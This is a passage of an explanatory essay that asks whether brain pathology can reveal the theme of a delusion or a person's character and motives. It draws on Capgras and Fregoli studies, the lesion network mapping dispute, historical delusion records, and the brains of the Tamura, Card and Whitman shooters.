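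Prediction-error theories, developed mainly to explain delusions in schizophrenia, are even less useful for reading a delusion's theme from the brain. On these theories, the brain compares its predictions with the information it receives and revises its beliefs when the two differ. Bortolotti and Miyazono describe an experiment in which people learned which foods caused allergic reactions. In healthy volunteers, part of the right prefrontal cortex was much more active when a prediction failed than when it succeeded. In people with delusions the difference was smaller, as if their brains signalled an error even when the prediction was correct. Someone in this state may find great significance in something trivial, such as the pattern of colours on the doors in a street, and come to believe that it contains a secret message. On this account, the fault explains why the person needs an explanation,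 but the subject of the delusion depends on what he happened to see.

### Patients who do not fit the theory

Fiacconi and colleagues compared two men with Lewy body dementia. J.H., 79, repeatedly insisted that his wife of 28 years was an impostor. Seeing her wedding ring and a wedding photograph did not change his mind, and he once asked his son how the son could be sure that she was his mother. D.F., 73, had hallucinations and occasionally felt that someone was following him, but he did not believe that anyone in his family was an impostor. A brain scan showed shrinkage in the inner part of J.H.'s frontal lobes that D.F. did not have.

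This fits the theory, although any two men will differ in many ways unrelated to a delusion. Under the theory, J.H.'s conscious recognition should be intact, but he was poor at recognising famous people from their faces and voices, though not from their names. D.F. did not have this problem. Fiacconi and colleagues suggest that a weak bodily response might make a face harder to recognise, in which case the two routes are not as separate as they seem.

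J.H.'s delusion also came and went. It was strongest when he was falling asleep or waking up, and he did not seem to remember the episodes afterwards. Between episodes he accepted that she was his wife, though he said she never felt the same to him. The shrinkage in his frontal lobes was there all the time, so a scan could not show whether he was having the delusion at a given moment.

Currell and colleagues searched the records of a mental health service in North London for a larger and more typical group. They found 34 people with the Capgras delusion and compared them with 84 from an earlier study in South London. In 30 of the 34 cases, the supposed impostor had replaced a relative or partner. But seven patients, and a quarter of those in the earlier study, believed that someone outside the family had been replaced. One of the seven believed this of the whole population of Great Britain.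 The theory cannot explain these cases, because people do not expect to feel warmth when they see a stranger.

Of the 34 London patients, 25 had other delusions as well, so their beliefs were not as narrowly themed as in the textbook case. Only 13 gave a reason for their belief. Six of them cited a physical difference in the impostor, and only two mentioned a sense of unfamiliarity. This is not strong evidence against the theory, since a person may respond to a missing feeling without being able to name it.

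The researchers found little sign of the expected brain damage. Seven patients had had CT scans, and although five were abnormal, only one showed a localised lesion. The abnormalities did not tend to be on the right. CT misses a lot of damage, and people whose delusion follows a stroke are more likely to be in a neurology ward than in a psychiatric clinic. Still, most people with the Capgras delusion in these clinics had schizophrenia or a related illness, and generations of pathologists have looked for a lesion in such illnesses without finding one.

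### Ten deluded patients among 874

To find out what a lesion does, it is better to start with people who have lesions and see who becomes deluded. Kakegawa, Isono and colleagues (2020), in *Incidence and lesions causative of delusional misidentification syndrome after stroke*, followed 874 people who entered two Japanese rehabilitation wards after a first stroke. Staff watched for signs that a patient mistook one person for another, and counted this as a delusion only if it recurred.

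None of the 874 developed the Capgras delusion, but ten developed the Fregoli delusion, the belief that a person they know is disguised as somebody else. The Fregoli delusion is almost the opposite of Capgras, because patients find too much familiarity in strangers rather than too little in people they know.

All ten patients with the delusion had damage in the right half of the brain, although more of the 874 patients had damage on the left. All ten also had left-sided neglect, which makes people ignore whatever is on their left and is common after right-sided strokes. The side of the lesion is therefore a clue, but only 3.4% of the 294 patients with right-sided lesions had the delusion, as did 8% of the 125 with neglect.

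Kakegawa and colleagues compared the ten patients with 24 others who had right-sided damage and neglect but no delusion. The deluded patients' lesions were concentrated around the right uncinate fasciculus, the same bundle of fibres that Bazarra Castro and colleagues suspected in their patient with episodes of religious conviction. If both teams are right, damage to one pathway can accompany very different beliefs.

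Nine of the ten deluded patients also had pusher syndrome, in which people push themselves over towards their paralysed side, but only two of the 24 others did. Some of the damage that the comparison picked out may therefore be related to posture. If the same proportions held among all 125 patients with neglect, about half of those who pushed would have had the delusion, so pushing would have been a better predictor of the delusion than the side of the stroke.

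In earlier case reports, by contrast, the Capgras delusion was more common than the Fregoli delusion. Kakegawa and colleagues cite a summary of 61 published cases of delusional misidentification after brain damage, 33 of which involved people rather than places or objects. Of those 33 patients, 17 had the Capgras delusion, 11 had the Fregoli delusion or a related one, and five had both kinds. The difference may arise because doctors are more likely to write up a man who thinks his wife is an impostor than one who mistakes a therapist for an old colleague. Kakegawa and colleagues also suggest that their own patients, who were living among strangers, might have had different delusions at home with their families. If so, where a patient is staying could affect even the theme of the delusion.

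Surroundings and personal history affected the details of the delusions. One patient greeted a nurse as his wife and told her she was late. Another saw golfing friends in the hospital cafeteria, a detail that a map of his lesions would not have helped predict. A third said a woman on the staff had once belonged to a pop group. Five of the ten also disowned or misperceived their paralysed left arm, and three of them said it belonged to a doctor, a mother or a wife.

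### From scattered lesions to a shared network

Lesions in different parts of the brain can cause the same symptom. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* gives the example of amnesia, which can follow damage outside the hippocampus. One possible explanation is that the lesions all disturb the same network. In 2015 Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues introduced lesion network mapping, a method for finding such networks.

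1. A researcher traces each patient's lesion onto a standard template of the brain.
2. She then turns to brain scans of healthy people, often a thousand of them, lying at rest. For each lesion, she calculates which parts of the healthy brains tend to become more or less active together with the place where the patient has damage. Averaging over the healthy people gives one map of connections for each patient.
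3. She lays the patients' maps on top of one another and looks for places that are connected to most of the lesions, for example to at least 75% of them.

The method never measures the patients' own connections. *Spatial neglect after subcortical stroke may reflect cortico-cortical disconnection* points out that this is partly an advantage, because nobody can measure the connections of tissue that a stroke has destroyed, and hospitals already have the scans that show where the lesion is. Researchers have used the method in more than 200 studies, including one of 17 lesions that caused delusional misidentification. If the method worked, a pathologist might be able to tell from a lesion's connections that it had caused the Capgras delusion, even if no earlier patient had damage in the same place.

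In December 2024 Martijn van den Heuvel, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, tried the method on psychosis data. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, he noticed that the published network for psychosis looked much like the ones for addiction and depression. He kept finding the same map in other papers. He could believe that psychosis and smoking had something in common, but not psychosis and migraine.

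### Adding up the rows of one table

Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, found a mathematical reason for the resemblance. All the information about healthy brains can go into one table, C, with a row and a column for every region. Each entry records how strongly two regions are active together. A second table, M, has a row for each patient, with a 1 for a damaged region and a 0 for the rest (or fractions, if the lesion covers several regions). Multiplying M by C picks out the rows of C that belong to the damaged regions, and the last step of the method adds them up:

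LNM = sum(M × C)

This short version produced almost the same maps as the standard software (average correlation 0.96) in less than ten seconds instead of ten hours or more. Table C is the same in every study that uses the same healthy volunteers. Only the rows that the researcher adds together differ from one disease to another.

A toy brain with five regions shows why this matters. Region 5 is a hub, linked to each of the others with a strength of 0.6. All the other links have a strength of 0.2, and no region is linked to itself. Disease A has two patients, one with a lesion in region 1 and one with a lesion in region 2. Disease B also has two, with lesions in regions 3 and 4.

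| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Region 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion in region 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lesion in region 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Map of disease A** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Lesion in region 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lesion in region 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Map of disease B** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

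The diseases damage entirely different regions, but their maps have a correlation of about 0.88. A researcher who counts only links stronger than 0.5 and looks for the region connected to every lesion will find region 5 for both diseases. She might then propose it as a target for treatment, although no patient has damage there and it would have ranked first wherever the lesions were.

As a researcher adds more scattered lesions, the map looks more like the sum of all the rows in C, which shows how well connected each region is. Even with two patients, the map of disease A has a correlation of 0.97 with that sum. The correlation is weaker in real brains, but van den Heuvel and colleagues found that it was already above 0.62 with 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for these studies.

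They then re-analysed 102 published networks from 72 studies. The average correlation between pairs of networks, ignoring sign, was 0.40, and some regions, such as the insula, appeared in up to 74% of the networks. The map for delusional misidentification had a correlation of 0.65 with the sum of the rows. The published map for the Capgras delusion was among those that resembled the maps for migraine, vertigo and addiction.

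Random lesions gave much the same result. In one test, van den Heuvel and colleagues started with a network based on lesions that had disturbed people's sense of controlling their own movements, then recalculated it a thousand times using random lesion locations. The random maps typically had a correlation of 0.84 with the real one.

The theoretical point seems right, but the published maps still differ from one another. Given the spread of values that van den Heuvel and colleagues report, two maps share on average a little over a fifth of their variation. The researchers also report that nine basic features of C account for 93% of the variation within the maps, and conclude that the maps contain no substantial information about particular diseases. This does not quite follow. Nine measurements might describe most of the variation in human faces and still be enough to tell two faces apart.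 Similarly, the maps' values for those nine features could differ reliably from one disease to another.

### The reply and the present state of the dispute

Fox and Shan Siddiqi, a psychiatrist at Harvard who has co-written more than 30 papers using the method, replied within weeks. According to Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, they mainly argued that the critics had left out specificity testing, in which researchers compare the lesions that cause one symptom with lesions that cause other symptoms and keep only the connections that differ. Siddiqi and Fox re-analysed their own data and concluded that the networks were specific to their conditions.

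In the toy brain, subtracting the map of disease B from that of disease A gives −0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. The hub disappears, as Siddiqi and Fox would expect. But the remaining numbers only reflect which regions had the lesions, because the toy brain contains no other difference between the diseases. A specificity test can therefore remove a false network even when no true one exists.

Van den Heuvel does not think that further testing can fix a method that draws every network from a single table. He and his colleagues had argued in their paper that specificity tests are too easy to pass. In their simulations with about 500,000 artificial lesions, 64% of the sets produced a significant network even when the lesions in each set overlapped only modestly, and 97% did when they overlapped somewhat more. A significant result may therefore show only that the lesions cluster in one part of the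 brain, which a researcher could have seen without using data from healthy volunteers.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried a stricter test in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They moved each set of lesions to random positions 10,000 times, keeping their sizes, shapes and degree of overlap. They then checked whether each point in the brain was connected to the real lesions more often than to the random ones. A hub has to pass a higher threshold because random lesions are often connected to it too.

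Lesions that had disturbed vision gave a network in the visual parts of the brain, and lesions that had caused amnesia gave one that included the hippocampus. Lesions linked to stuttering also gave a network, but those linked to migraine did not, and neither did a mixture of lesions from different conditions or a set of artificial ones. Van den Heuvel and colleagues had also run a test with random lesions, and 70 of the 78 maps they could check had failed it. The two teams disagree about whether the method is worth saving, but their results fit the view that some of the published networks are real and many are not.

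Fox has acknowledged that he and his colleagues never published clear instructions for the whole procedure, so other researchers could easily miss the importance of specificity testing. Researchers still use the method, with more controls. *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application*, for example, compared 21 cases with random networks and with networks from 97 lesions that had caused other symptoms. Askham also mentions a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict people's difficulties after a stroke, though its developers objected that the study had not followed their usual procedure.

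Cui and colleagues did not test the Capgras or Fregoli delusions, so the published network for delusional misidentification is still in doubt. They did examine anosognosia, in which people are unaware of a disability or deny it. Patients who denied being paralysed and patients who denied being blind had lesions linked to a shared network, but the first group's lesions were also linked to areas that control movement, and the second group's to visual areas. This is the clearest sign so far that the site of a lesion can indicate what a false belief is about. It is also unsurprising, because the belief is about the disability that the lesion caused, and only someone who is blind can wrongly deny being blind. Most delusions are not about the effects of a lesion.

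### Where the subject matter comes from

Ellis and Young's remark about "extant technology" implies that part of a delusion comes from outside the brain. Researchers can check this in old hospital records, which show what patients believed as the world around them changed.

*Psychopathology of schizophrenia in Ljubljana (Slovenia) from 1881 to 2000* (Škodlar, Kocmur and Dernovsek, 2008) examined the records of 120 randomly selected patients with schizophrenia on their first admission to the city's psychiatric hospital. Delusions of persecution and delusions that ordinary events referred to the patient became much more common after the political regime changed in 1941. Delusions with technical themes and delusions of being influenced or controlled from outside increased after radio spread in the 1920s and television in the 1950s.

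That is an average of one patient per year, so the timing of these changes is uncertain. Škodlar and colleagues also found a striking increase in first-rank symptoms after the 1950s, when the ideas of Kurt Schneider, who drew up the list of these symptoms, became popular. His list includes the feeling of being controlled from outside. Some of the apparent effect of television may therefore be due to psychiatrists starting to ask about outside control and record the answers.

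American records show a similar trend. The review *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (2026) describes a study by Cannon and Kramer of hospital records from 1913 to 1999. Persecution was the theme for 78 of 102 patients (76%). Delusions involving technology, such as the telephone, radio, television and radar, became more common over the century. The supposed persecutors also changed with world events, with patients fearing the Germans during the Second World War and Communists and spies during the Cold War.

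The largest modern study in the review covers 228 adults with psychosis who attended a day programme in Los Angeles between 2016 and 2024. Of the 201 who had delusions, 104 (52%) mentioned new technology. Forty believed someone had hacked their phone, computer or home network. Others found hidden messages in Instagram posts or thought their lives were a television show, and one woman became frightened when the name of the Twitter app on her phone changed to X.

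The odds that a patient would mention technology rose by about 15% with each later year of admission. Over seven years that would multiply the odds by 2.7, but the margin of error runs from hardly any change to a sixfold increase. The researchers worked from clinical notes, and staff may have asked about phones more often as they became aware of the pattern. The programme admitted only people with stable housing who were not using drugs or alcohol, so its patients were not typical of people with schizophrenia.

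The three studies have different weaknesses, but in all of them the details of delusions follow the culture. Older cases fit the same pattern. In 1810 Haslam described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a gang was controlling him with an "air loom" that worked by magnetically charged gases. The review groups Matthews with recent patients who think an algorithm is reading their thoughts. It also notes that some people with delusions about the internet had only heard of it and never used it.

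Broad themes change less. Persecution was the most common theme in Los Angeles and in the American hospital records, and the review treats categories such as persecution and grandeur as stable across cultures and periods. This seems only partly true, since persecution became more common in the Ljubljana records under a new regime. A stable theme might reflect something about how brains malfunction, but it might equally arise because people in every society have enemies and worry about them.

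The subject matter of a delusion is at least partly in the brain. A woman who thinks that her phone is bugged has learned what phones are and who might want to listen, and learning changes the brain. But most of what she has learned is presumably stored in tissue that works normally, so a pathologist who wanted to know what she believed would have to look there rather than at a lesion. Externalists would add that even a complete description of her brain might leave out part of what her belief is about.

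### What a pathologist could infer from Edwin's stroke

Edwin's pathologist can see that a stroke caused a lesion on the right side of his brain, so she reaches the second level for the stroke. She cannot tell that he was deluded, and she should guess that he wasn't, because about 97% of patients with right-sided lesions in the Japanese wards had no delusion about who people were.

If a colleague told her that Edwin did have a delusion, and that it began after the stroke, she could reasonably guess that it concerned the identity of other people, because delusions of this kind are known to follow right-sided damage. This is part of the third level. But she could not say with any confidence whether Edwin had taken his wife for a stranger (the Capgras delusion) or strangers for his friends (the Fregoli delusion). Capgras outnumbers Fregoli by 17 to 11 in the published case reports, but the Japanese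 wards had ten cases of Fregoli and none of Capgras.

If her colleague also told her that it was the Capgras delusion, she could guess that it involved a close relative or partner, as it did in 30 of the 34 London cases. The theory can explain this pattern, since people respond most strongly to the faces of those they love and would most notice losing that response. But to guess that it was Clara, she would need to know whom Edwin had lived with, which she couldn't learn from his brain lesion. The lesion also couldn't explain why he changed the locks in March, since he had the same scar in February.

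## Can a brain reveal a person's character or motives?

After a mass shooting, people want to know why the killer did it, and some hope that a pathologist can find the answer in his brain. In three well-known American cases, the killer's brain was abnormal, but experts disagreed each time about what the abnormality had to do with the killings.

### Shane Tamura's note

On 28 July 2025 Shane Tamura, a 27-year-old casino worker from Las Vegas, killed four people in the Manhattan office tower that houses the headquarters of the National Football League (NFL), then shot himself in the chest. Officials told Newsday that he had meant to attack the league's offices but took the wrong lift. He had played football at school but never professionally. In a three-page note he was carrying, he wrote that he believed he had chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a brain disease that can follow repeated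 blows to the head. He accused the league of concealing the danger to protect its profits, and asked whoever found him to study his brain.

The city's medical examiner found "unambiguous diagnostic evidence" of low-stage CTE, according to CBS News' *Midtown Manhattan mass shooting gunman had low-stage CTE, medical examiner finds*. The examiner's office said that the physical and mental effects of CTE "remain under study", and did not say that the disease had caused the shooting.

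Everything that investigators know about Tamura's motive comes from what he wrote and where he went. Even if the examiner had found no CTE, Tamura would still have thought that football had ruined his brain, and he would still have blamed the NFL. He could not have known that he was right, because doctors can diagnose CTE only after death. An examiner with the brain but not the note might have guessed that he had played a contact sport, since pathologists find CTE in fewer than 1% of the brains in ordinary brain banks. But she would have had no reason to suspect a grievance, let alone one against the NFL's management.

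The disease could still have weakened his restraint. Chris Nowinski, a campaigner on CTE whom Tamura named in the note, told CBS News there was "no question" that cell death in the frontal lobes affects judgement and behaviour, but warned against concluding that this was why Tamura did it. Daniel Daneshvar, a brain injury specialist at Harvard, told Newsday that even low-stage CTE could cause problems with impulse control, though nobody can work out which process is responsible for a person's actions. Tamura had also twice been in hospital during mental health crises, and in 2022 his mother told an emergency operator that he was threatening to kill himself and had depression, migraines and insomnia.

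### What a base rate would add

To judge whether a finding contributed to a killing, we would need to know how often people with the finding kill, and how often similar people without it do. If the two groups are alike in other respects, the share of killings in the first group that would not have happened without the finding is roughly:

excess share = (rate with the finding − rate without it) / rate with the finding

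A brain abnormality may well have caused what someone did and still be of little use for predicting it. Suppose that 2 in 100,000 young men with low-stage CTE commit murder in a given year, compared with 1 in 100,000 similar men without it. Half of the murders by men with CTE would then be beyond the usual rate, so the odds would be about even that any one of those murderers would not have killed without CTE. Yet 99,998 of every 100,000 men with CTE would kill nobody that year.

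Nobody has these rates for CTE. The nearest substitute comes from a Boston brain bank for people exposed to repeated head impacts, mostly American football players. *CTE neuropathology alone is associated with dementia and cognitive symptoms* (Layden, Groh and colleagues, 2026) covers 614 of its donors, excluding those with Alzheimer's disease and other major degenerative diseases.

Pathologists diagnose CTE from clumps of the protein tau, which also forms the tangles of Alzheimer's disease. In CTE the tau collects in nerve cells around small blood vessels, at the bottom of the folds in the brain's surface. Stage I means one or two such spots, usually in the frontal lobes, and stage II means several. By stage III the tau has reached the inner part of the temporal lobes, and by stage IV it is widespread. The pathologists staged each brain without knowing the person's history, and relatives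 rated the person's mood and behaviour without knowing the pathologists' findings.

| CTE stage | Donors | Average impulsiveness score | Had dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 248 | 75.9 | 16% |
| I | 89 | 77.2 | 13% |
| II | 82 | 78.2 | 24% |
| III | 135 | 73.5 | 53% |
| IV | 60 | 75.4 | 82% |

Dementia was much more common in the later stages, partly because those donors were older. After adjustment for age, donors with stage IV still had about 4.5 times the odds of dementia. Impulsiveness scores barely differed between stages. The gap between donors with low-stage CTE and those with none was roughly a tenth of the standard deviation of individuals' scores, which was about 17. Layden and colleagues found no significant link between any stage and any of their five scales of mood and behaviour. Nowinski and Daneshvar both co-wrote the study.

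Donors closer to Tamura's age show the same pattern. *Young Amateur Contact Sport Athletes Are At Risk for Structural Brain Injuries* (Abdolmohammadi, Babcock and colleagues, 2025) examined 180 donors to the same bank who died before they were 30. Seventy had CTE, mostly mild. Suicide was the most common cause of death, and many donors had had cognitive or behavioural problems, but symptoms and causes of death did not differ between donors with and without CTE.

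If these results applied to Tamura, the excess share would be close to zero. That is less certain because the scales measured impulsiveness and poor self-control, not violence, and because families are more likely to donate a brain when something has gone wrong. Donors without CTE had usually had troubles with some other cause, and suicide accounted for 40% of deaths in that group in the larger study. Comparing them with troubled men who had CTE could hide a real effect of the disease. All the donors had also taken repeated blows to the head, so the comparison can't show whether the blows themselves change behaviour.

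Professional players provide a cruder check. Mass General Brigham's *Study estimates that 75% of former NFL players who died between 2008-2023* (2026) describes an attempt to correct for which families choose to donate. Researchers had found CTE in 362 of 387 players' brains. They estimated that players with cognitive symptoms were about five times as likely as others to become donors, and that 74.5% of all 2,362 players who died in those years, or about 1,760 men, had CTE. If one in a hundred of these men had killed someone, there would have been about 18 killers, and killings by former NFL players make national news. The best-known case is Aaron Hernandez, who had stage III CTE and was serving a sentence for murder when he killed himself in 2017. So CTE very rarely leads to murder. But murder is also rare among men without CTE, and this check can't rule out a doubled risk.

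### Robert Card

In October 2023 Robert Card, a 40-year-old army reservist, killed 18 people in Lewiston, Maine, and then himself. The state's chief medical examiner sent what remained of his brain to Ann McKee, who runs the chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE) centre at Boston University. The Concussion Legacy Foundation's press release, *Family of Robert Card II releases findings of his brain tissue analysis*, reports that the white matter, the fibres that connect different parts of the brain, had degenerated significantly, with inflammation and damage to small blood vessels. Card did not have CTE. McKee wrote that she could not say with certainty that the damage underlay the changes in his behaviour, but that brain injury "likely played a role in his symptoms".

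Her statement concerned only Card's symptoms. She later told Terhune (2025), in *What the Lewiston Shooter's Brain Injury Can Tell Us About Blast Exposure*, that she could not say the injury had caused him to kill 18 people. She said it had probably contributed, but she did not know how much.

Two other experts, neither of whom had examined the tissue, disagreed about even the smaller claim. Alexandra Filippakis, a neurologist, told Newsday (2024) that damage of the kind McKee described is common and can come from ageing, high blood pressure or smoking. James Stone, a radiologist who studies blast exposure, thought the changes looked profound and found it hard to imagine that they had not affected Card's behaviour.

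They also disagreed about what caused the damage. Card had spent years as an instructor on a grenade range, and McKee thought that repeated blasts were the most likely cause. The Army replied that his exposure had been relatively minor and pointed to a 2008 fall from a roof in which he broke his neck. McKee said she had never seen this pattern after a single fall. But she had based her conclusion about the blasts partly on what Card's family told her team about his work and his lack of sports injuries. Using this history was sensible medicine, but the evidence about the grenades, like the evidence of Tamura's grievance, came from outside the brain tissue.

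No one has published a rate of violence among people with the same damage. McKee said in *BU CTE Center*, a Boston University article on the findings, that her team had seen similar behaviour, including violence, in other people with such injuries. Those cases don't give a rate, because we don't know how many people have the same damage and are not violent, though there are probably many. Among the Boston donors who did not have CTE, 29% had moderate or severe thinning of the white matter, although this may not be the same condition as Card's.

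Card's behaviour gave much clearer warning than his brain could have. His relatives told the police months before the shooting that he had become paranoid and had guns. He spent two weeks in a psychiatric unit that summer, and doctors diagnosed psychosis. On 15 September, almost six weeks before the shooting, his friend and fellow reservist Sean Hodgson texted an Army supervisor, "I believe he's going to snap and do a mass shooting."

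### Charles Whitman's tumour

Before Tamura, another killer had asked for his brain to be examined. Early on 1 August 1966, Charles Whitman, a 25-year-old student and former marine, killed his mother and his wife in Austin, Texas. In notes he left, he described severe headaches and violent thoughts he could not explain, and asked for an autopsy to see whether anything was physically wrong. Shortly before noon, he began shooting at strangers from the University of Texas tower.

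The pathologist who performed the autopsy, Coleman de Chenar, found a tumour the size of a pecan. According to Time's *The Madman in the Tower*, he was certain it had not caused Whitman's headaches and dismissed the idea that it had affected him at all. The autopsy report, reproduced in SchoolShooters.info's *Charles Whitman's Autopsy Report*, includes the words "no correlation with psychosis".

The governor of Texas then appointed a committee of more than 30 experts, which took the tumour more seriously. The Daily Texan's *Fifty years later brain tumor possible cause* (2016), which reprints a news report from September 1966, states that the tumour was malignant and would have killed Whitman within a year without treatment. The committee concluded that the tumour's relationship to his actions "cannot be established with clarity", but said it might conceivably have made it harder for him to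 control himself. The Daily Texan's *Play deprivation seen as one of the factors* (2016) reports that the committee's pathologists found no evidence that the tumour had interrupted any pathway in a way that would cause detectable neurological signs. A psychiatrist who studied Whitman's life put more weight on an overbearing father and a childhood without play.

Whitman's biographer Gary Lavergne wrote in 1997 that nearly all the doctors and criminologists who knew the case had judged the tumour "innocent". Other writers suspect that it pressed on his amygdala and made him violent.

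Brain tumours could cause most of the mass shootings committed by people who have them, even though most people with brain tumours never hurt anyone. The share they cause depends on how the rate of shootings among patients compares with the rate among other people, and both rates may be tiny. Suppose that one adult in ten million commits a mass shooting in a given year, and that a malignant brain tumour makes this ten times as likely. American doctors diagnose more than 10,000 people a year with the most common type. If each of them lived for about a year, we would expect roughly one mass shooting by such a patient per century. No one would notice a pattern, yet tumours would cause nine in ten of these shootings. If tumours had no effect, we would expect one per thousand years. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Whitman's case has stayed open. We can't tell which figure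 is closer to the truth from a single shooting that people remember because he had a tumour.

Almost nine hours passed between Whitman's second killing and his first shots from the tower, and he used them to prepare. This is some evidence against a sudden loss of control.

### Damage that changes how people behave

Studies that start with brain damage and count what follows provide much better evidence that such damage can change character. The clearest example is behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, which destroys nerve cells in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually in middle age. Its first signs are often changes in conduct rather than memory. A considerate man may become rude, reckless or indifferent to his family.

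Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues reported in 2015 on the records of 2,397 patients at a memory clinic in San Francisco. Of 171 with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, 64 (37%) had begun to break the law, compared with 42 of 545 (8%) with Alzheimer's disease. The usual offences were theft, traffic violations, trespassing, unwanted sexual advances and urinating in public. About 6% of patients with the behavioural variant had been violent, compared with 2% of those with Alzheimer's.

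Patients with Alzheimer's are a useful comparison because they also have dementia and were seen at the same clinic. If the behavioural variant patients would have offended at the Alzheimer's rate with a different dementia, their disease accounts for about 79% of the offenders among them, or (37.4 − 7.7) / 37.4. It is therefore reasonable to blame the disease when a patient with no previous record starts shoplifting at 58. Families are more likely to seek help when a relative is in trouble, so the clinic's patients were not typical of everyone with the disease, but that bias is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

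Frontal wounds have a weaker effect. In 1996, Jordan Grafman and colleagues published a study of American Vietnam War veterans with penetrating head injuries. Men with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes scored highest for aggression, though most of it was verbal. About 14% of veterans with frontal damage had been in fights or had damaged property, compared with about 4% of veterans without a head injury.

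If a pathologist who knew these studies found severe wasting in a stranger's frontal lobes, with the protein deposits typical of frontotemporal dementia, she could predict with some confidence that his conduct had changed for the worse in his last years. This is a limited success at the third level. The same deposits can occur in people whose main symptom is the loss of language, so she would have to rely on where the damage was worst. If she also predicted crime, she would be wrong more than six times in ten, and a prediction of violence would be wrong about fifteen times in sixteen.

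She also wouldn't know what the man was like before the damage. It might have made a gentle man coarse or a coarse man impossible to live with, and the wasted tissue would look much the same either way. To learn what he had been like for the previous fifty years, she would have to ask someone who knew him.

### Sixty-one lesions and two networks

Aggression can follow tumours, strokes and injuries in many different parts of the brain. Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, looked for something these lesions have in common. They searched thousands of abstracts and found 61 published cases of people who became aggressive or irritable after a lesion visible on a scan. The lesions damaged the frontal lobe in 23 cases and the temporal lobe in 22, and no single region was damaged in more than half.

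When the researchers applied lesion network mapping, the lesions fell into two groups. Fourteen were linked to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes important for motivation and control. The other 47 were linked to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which Miller and colleagues associate with self-restraint. Both groups' networks differed from those of 716 lesions that had caused other symptoms.

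The objections that van den Heuvel and colleagues raised to the method apply here too. Even without them, two of the resemblances that Miller and colleagues report make it harder to infer behaviour from a network. Of the 22 other conditions they checked, akinetic mutism, in which people hardly move or speak, was most like the first aggression network, and confabulation, in which people sincerely report false memories, was most like the second. A pathologist who recognised the first network would not know whether to expect a patient who had been violent or one who had hardly moved or spoken.

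The two networks also did not correspond to two kinds of aggressive person. Two raters read the case reports without knowing which group each patient belonged to, and the descriptions of remorse, impulsiveness, mood and sexual behaviour did not distinguish the groups. A larger share of the second group had committed crimes (25 of 47, compared with 5 of 14 in the first), but the first group was so small that this difference could easily be chance.

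The study gives no rate of aggression either, because Miller and colleagues included only patients who had become aggressive. The original reports did not describe the behaviour of 11 of these patients, who were included because their crimes were violent. Someone with an identical lesion who stayed even-tempered would not have been included, and doctors would probably not have written about him. Miller and colleagues note that many patients with frontal injuries do not become aggressive.

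Where the reports had enough detail, most of the aggression after these lesions was an impulsive reaction to provocation. The attacks by Tamura and Whitman don't fit this pattern well, because both were planned. Tamura travelled across the country to a particular building, and Whitman carried an arsenal up a tower. Brain damage might still have weakened their restraint.

### Thousands of healthy brains

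People without brain lesions also differ in character. If these differences are in the brain, as nearly everyone assumes, a scanner might detect them. From the 1990s onwards, researchers scanned healthy volunteers and reported links between traits and brain features, such as a larger amygdala or stronger connections between two regions. Some of these studies, called brain-wide association studies, search the whole brain for links with behaviour.

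In 2022 Scott Marek and colleagues tested how strong these links are, using scans of about 50,000 people from three large projects. The median correlation between a brain measure and a psychological or behavioural measure was 0.01, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Only 1% of the correlations exceeded 0.06, and the largest that was replicated in a second sample was 0.16.

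Typical studies had included about 25 people, a sample so small that a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.1, every significant result is at least four times too large, and some point in the wrong direction. Researchers need nearly 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, and about 2,200 for one of 0.06. They need even more when they search thousands of connections at once and must guard against chance findings. This is why Marek and colleagues concluded that such studies require thousands of participants.

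Suppose that some measurement of the brain has a correlation of 0.1 with suspiciousness, and that Edwin's measurement is above average. Squaring the correlation gives 0.01, so the measurement accounts for 1% of the variation in suspiciousness between people. If both follow bell curves, the chance that Edwin is also more suspicious than average is:

1/2 + arcsin(0.1) / π ≈ 0.53

Someone who guessed in this way about 100 people would be right about 53 times, three more than by tossing a coin. For such guesses to be right 90% of the time, the correlation would have to be about 0.95. Even if Edwin's measurement were two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98% of people's, the chance that he was more suspicious than average would be only 58%. Clara or any of his customers could have judged his suspiciousness more accurately.

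We can infer very little about one person from a correlation of 0.1. It can still be worth knowing, because over a large population it may point to a cause, and small effects can add up.

### Do longer scans help?

Part of the weakness comes from poor measurement. If a person's scan gives a different result each time, it can't correlate strongly with anything. The correlation that researchers observe is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities:

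observed r = true r × √(reliability of the scan × reliability of the test)

If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.2 will appear as 0.1. Leon Ooi and colleagues showed in 2025 that longer scans improve predictions of individual traits and can be cheaper than recruiting more people. On average, scans of about 30 minutes were the most cost-effective, whereas many large projects had used scans of about ten minutes. McIntosh (2026), in *Commentary on Ooi et al. 2025*, welcomes the result and notes that the gains were largest for models that combine many connections. Marek and colleagues had also found that such models did better than single connections.

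This is a good answer to the charge that the approach is hopeless, but it doesn't mean that a brain scan can reliably reveal a person's character. In the example, perfect measurement would raise the correlation from 0.1 to 0.2 and the share of correct guesses from 53% to 56%. A combined model that reached a correlation of 0.4 would guess correctly 63% of the time.

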